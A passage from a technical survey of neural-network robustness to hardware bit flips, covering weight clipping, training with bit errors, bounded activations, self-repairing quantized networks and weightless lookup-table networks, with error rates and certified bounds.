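| Unsigned instead of signed integers | 4.42% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to nearest instead of truncating | 4.32% | 11.28% |

They attribute the gain from unsigned integers to the sign bit, which no longer matches the weight's sign when the grid is asymmetric. This explanation is doubtful, because flipping a given bit moves a weight by the same distance in both encodings. Rounding matters even more at 4 bits, where it reduced the error from 90.4% to 5.75% in a network with clipped weights and a bit error rate of only 0.05%.

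Weight clipping keeps every weight between −w and w during training, for example with w = 0.1. A smaller range reduces the absolute error from each bit flip, but this alone would not help, because smaller weights also shrink the logits, and robustness depends on the size of the error relative to the margin.

Suppose that a logit receives 50 features, all equal to 1, and that five weights of 1 and 45 of 0 produce a margin of 5. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes the margin by about 1, or a fifth. If no weight may exceed 0.1 during training, the network can reach a margin of 5 only by using all 50 weights, and one flip then changes it by about 0.1, or a fiftieth. Training pushes the network to use more weights because the loss falls as the differences between logits grow. Simply dividing the original weights by ten would not help, because the margin and the damage would shrink by the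 same factor.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network to give the correct class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, which requires smaller differences between logits. At a bit error rate of 1%, this change raised the test error from 13.1% to 29.4%.

Clipping can also strengthen a worst-case certificate relative to the weight range. In the 50-feature example, the last-layer formula gives a certified radius of 0.05 with or without clipping. That radius is 2.5% of the range if weights run from −1 to 1, and 25% if they are clipped to between −0.1 and 0.1. Stutz and colleagues report experiments in which clipping also made trained networks more resilient when every weight changed by a limited amount, but these experiments don't prove a guarantee.

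### Training with bit errors

Stutz and colleagues then add random bit errors during training. At each step, they run the network once with clean weights and once with freshly flipped bits, and use both results to update the clean weights. They start flipping bits only when the loss has fallen far enough, because flipping them earlier can stop the network from learning.

| Training (8 bits unless stated) | Test error without faults | At 1% bit errors | At 1.5% bit errors |
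|---|---|---|---|
| Improved encoding only | 4.32% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| Clipping, one limit | 4.82% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| Clipping, limit for each layer | 4.96% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| Clipping for each layer and bit errors | 4.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |
| The same at 4 bits | 4.83% | 6.65% | 7.48% |

Most of the improvement comes from clipping, which needs no fault model. Training on the fixed error pattern of one chip works much less well. A network trained on one pattern with 2.5% of bits wrong had a test error of 7.9% on that pattern, but 14.1% when only some of the same errors were present. Training on random errors also worked for patterns measured on real chips, including one whose errors line up along memory columns.

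These gains directly improve guarantees based on sampling. Suppose that each of 10,000 test images gets its own random pattern of bit errors, and that the network misclassifies images at the rates in the table. At a 1% bit error rate, the upper limit on the true classification error rate, with 99% confidence, would fall from about 33% to about 7%.

A similar method trains on adversarially chosen bit flips. It reduced the error under attacks of up to 320 flips from over 90% to 26.2%, but a stronger attack might do more damage.

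### Capping the damage of a flip

Another approach limits the network's activations. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) replaces ReLUs with bounded activation functions. Flipping the top exponent bit in 32-bit floating-point weights gave a mean error rate of 35.45% with ReLUs, compared with 17.85% and 15.02% with two bounded functions. Most of the remaining errors come from weights between 1 and 2 in magnitude. The flip turns these weights into NaN, which bounding the activations alone cannot fix.

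Capping a neuron's output also makes a proof possible. If a neuron in the last hidden layer can output only values between 0 and 2, and its weights to the two competing logits differ by 0.3, then no corruption of its incoming weights can reduce the margin by more than 0.6. This limit holds even for exponent flips, provided that the check also replaces NaN with a permitted value. With the cap, a corrupted weight of any size can be treated as a faulty neuron with a limited output, which is the case El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound covers. Weights in the last layer act directly on the logits, so they need their own limit.

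Integer networks need such caps less. Ma and Bloom (2026) note in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* that storing weights as 8-bit integers often removes most of the risk of catastrophic failure.

Ma and Bloom try to repair the errors that remain. They train each row of weights to lie close to a fixed low-dimensional subspace. When the network runs, their method flags outlying weights and rebuilds them from the others. On six regression tasks with simulated radiation, the median time before the network's error rose by 5% was 2.04 times as long as without protection, compared with 1.62 times for a standard error-correcting code. The method can miss bit flips that do not produce outliers, so it has no worst-case guarantee.

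### Lookup tables instead of weights

Bacellar and colleagues extend their error formula for integer weights to other number formats, again assuming that bits flip independently at rate p. They conclude that low precision, sparse connections, bounded activations and few layers all help a network withstand bit flips, whatever the training data.

They rank binary weights, which are either −1 or 1, above 8-bit integers, even though the variance per weight relative to the largest weight is about 4p for binary weights and only 1.35p for 8-bit ones. Binary weights do better because all of them are as large as the format allows. Their noise relative to a typical weight is therefore lower whenever the typical 8-bit weight is below about 58% of the largest. Clipping helps for much the same reason.

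They also found that wider networks fail sooner, which seems to contradict the benefit of spreading a decision over many weights. This may be because the width tests used 32-bit floating point. At a bit error rate of 1 in 100,000, an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons has an average of about eight flipped top exponent bits, compared with about 0.5 for one with 64.

At their limit, these trends lead to networks without weights. Each neuron uses a few input bits, say six, as an address in a table of 64 stored bits and outputs the bit at that address. In the last layer, each table votes for one class, and the class with the most votes wins. Bacellar and colleagues prove that one flipped table bit changes a neuron's output for only one of the 64 possible addresses. Larger tables do not help at a fixed bit error rate p, though. They contain more bits that can flip, so the bit a neuron reads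 is still wrong with probability p.

This structure permits a simple worst-case certificate. In a two-layer network where each first-layer output feeds at most six tables, one flip can change at most six votes. Six flips anywhere in the tables can therefore change at most 36 votes, which is too few to change the decision if the correct class leads by 40. With more layers, the number of votes one flip can affect may multiply.

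The network tolerates far more flips when they are random. Suppose each of two classes has its own 200 voting tables, the correct class leads by 120 votes to 80, and 10% of the last layer's bits flip. The expected lead falls from 40 to 32, with a standard deviation of 6, so a tie is more than five standard deviations away.

In tests on images, spoken keywords and machine sounds, the lookup networks lost about 2% of accuracy with 10% of bits flipped and 8% with 20% flipped. Standard convolutional networks with floating-point weights collapsed with 1% flipped, and a binary one failed at a slightly higher rate. But a network with weights can tolerate 1% of bits being flipped, since the clipped 8-bit network that Stutz and colleagues trained had an error of only 6.4% on CIFAR-10 at that rate.

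At extreme fault rates, lookup networks with an even number of layers regain some accuracy. If every stored bit flips, the first layer outputs the opposite of each correct bit. The second layer then receives an inverted address and reads an inverted table. The two inversions cancel whenever the table originally held opposite bits at opposite addresses. Bacellar and colleagues found this to be common enough for accuracy to recover visibly. Networks with an odd number of layers tend to give inverted outputs instead. The published proof for even depths assumes that every layer receives inverted addresses. That cannot be true when the previous layer's outputs are correct again, but treating the layers in pairs fixes the proof.

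Lookup networks can be slightly less accurate than ordinary ones when there are no faults. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown lookup tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or language model.
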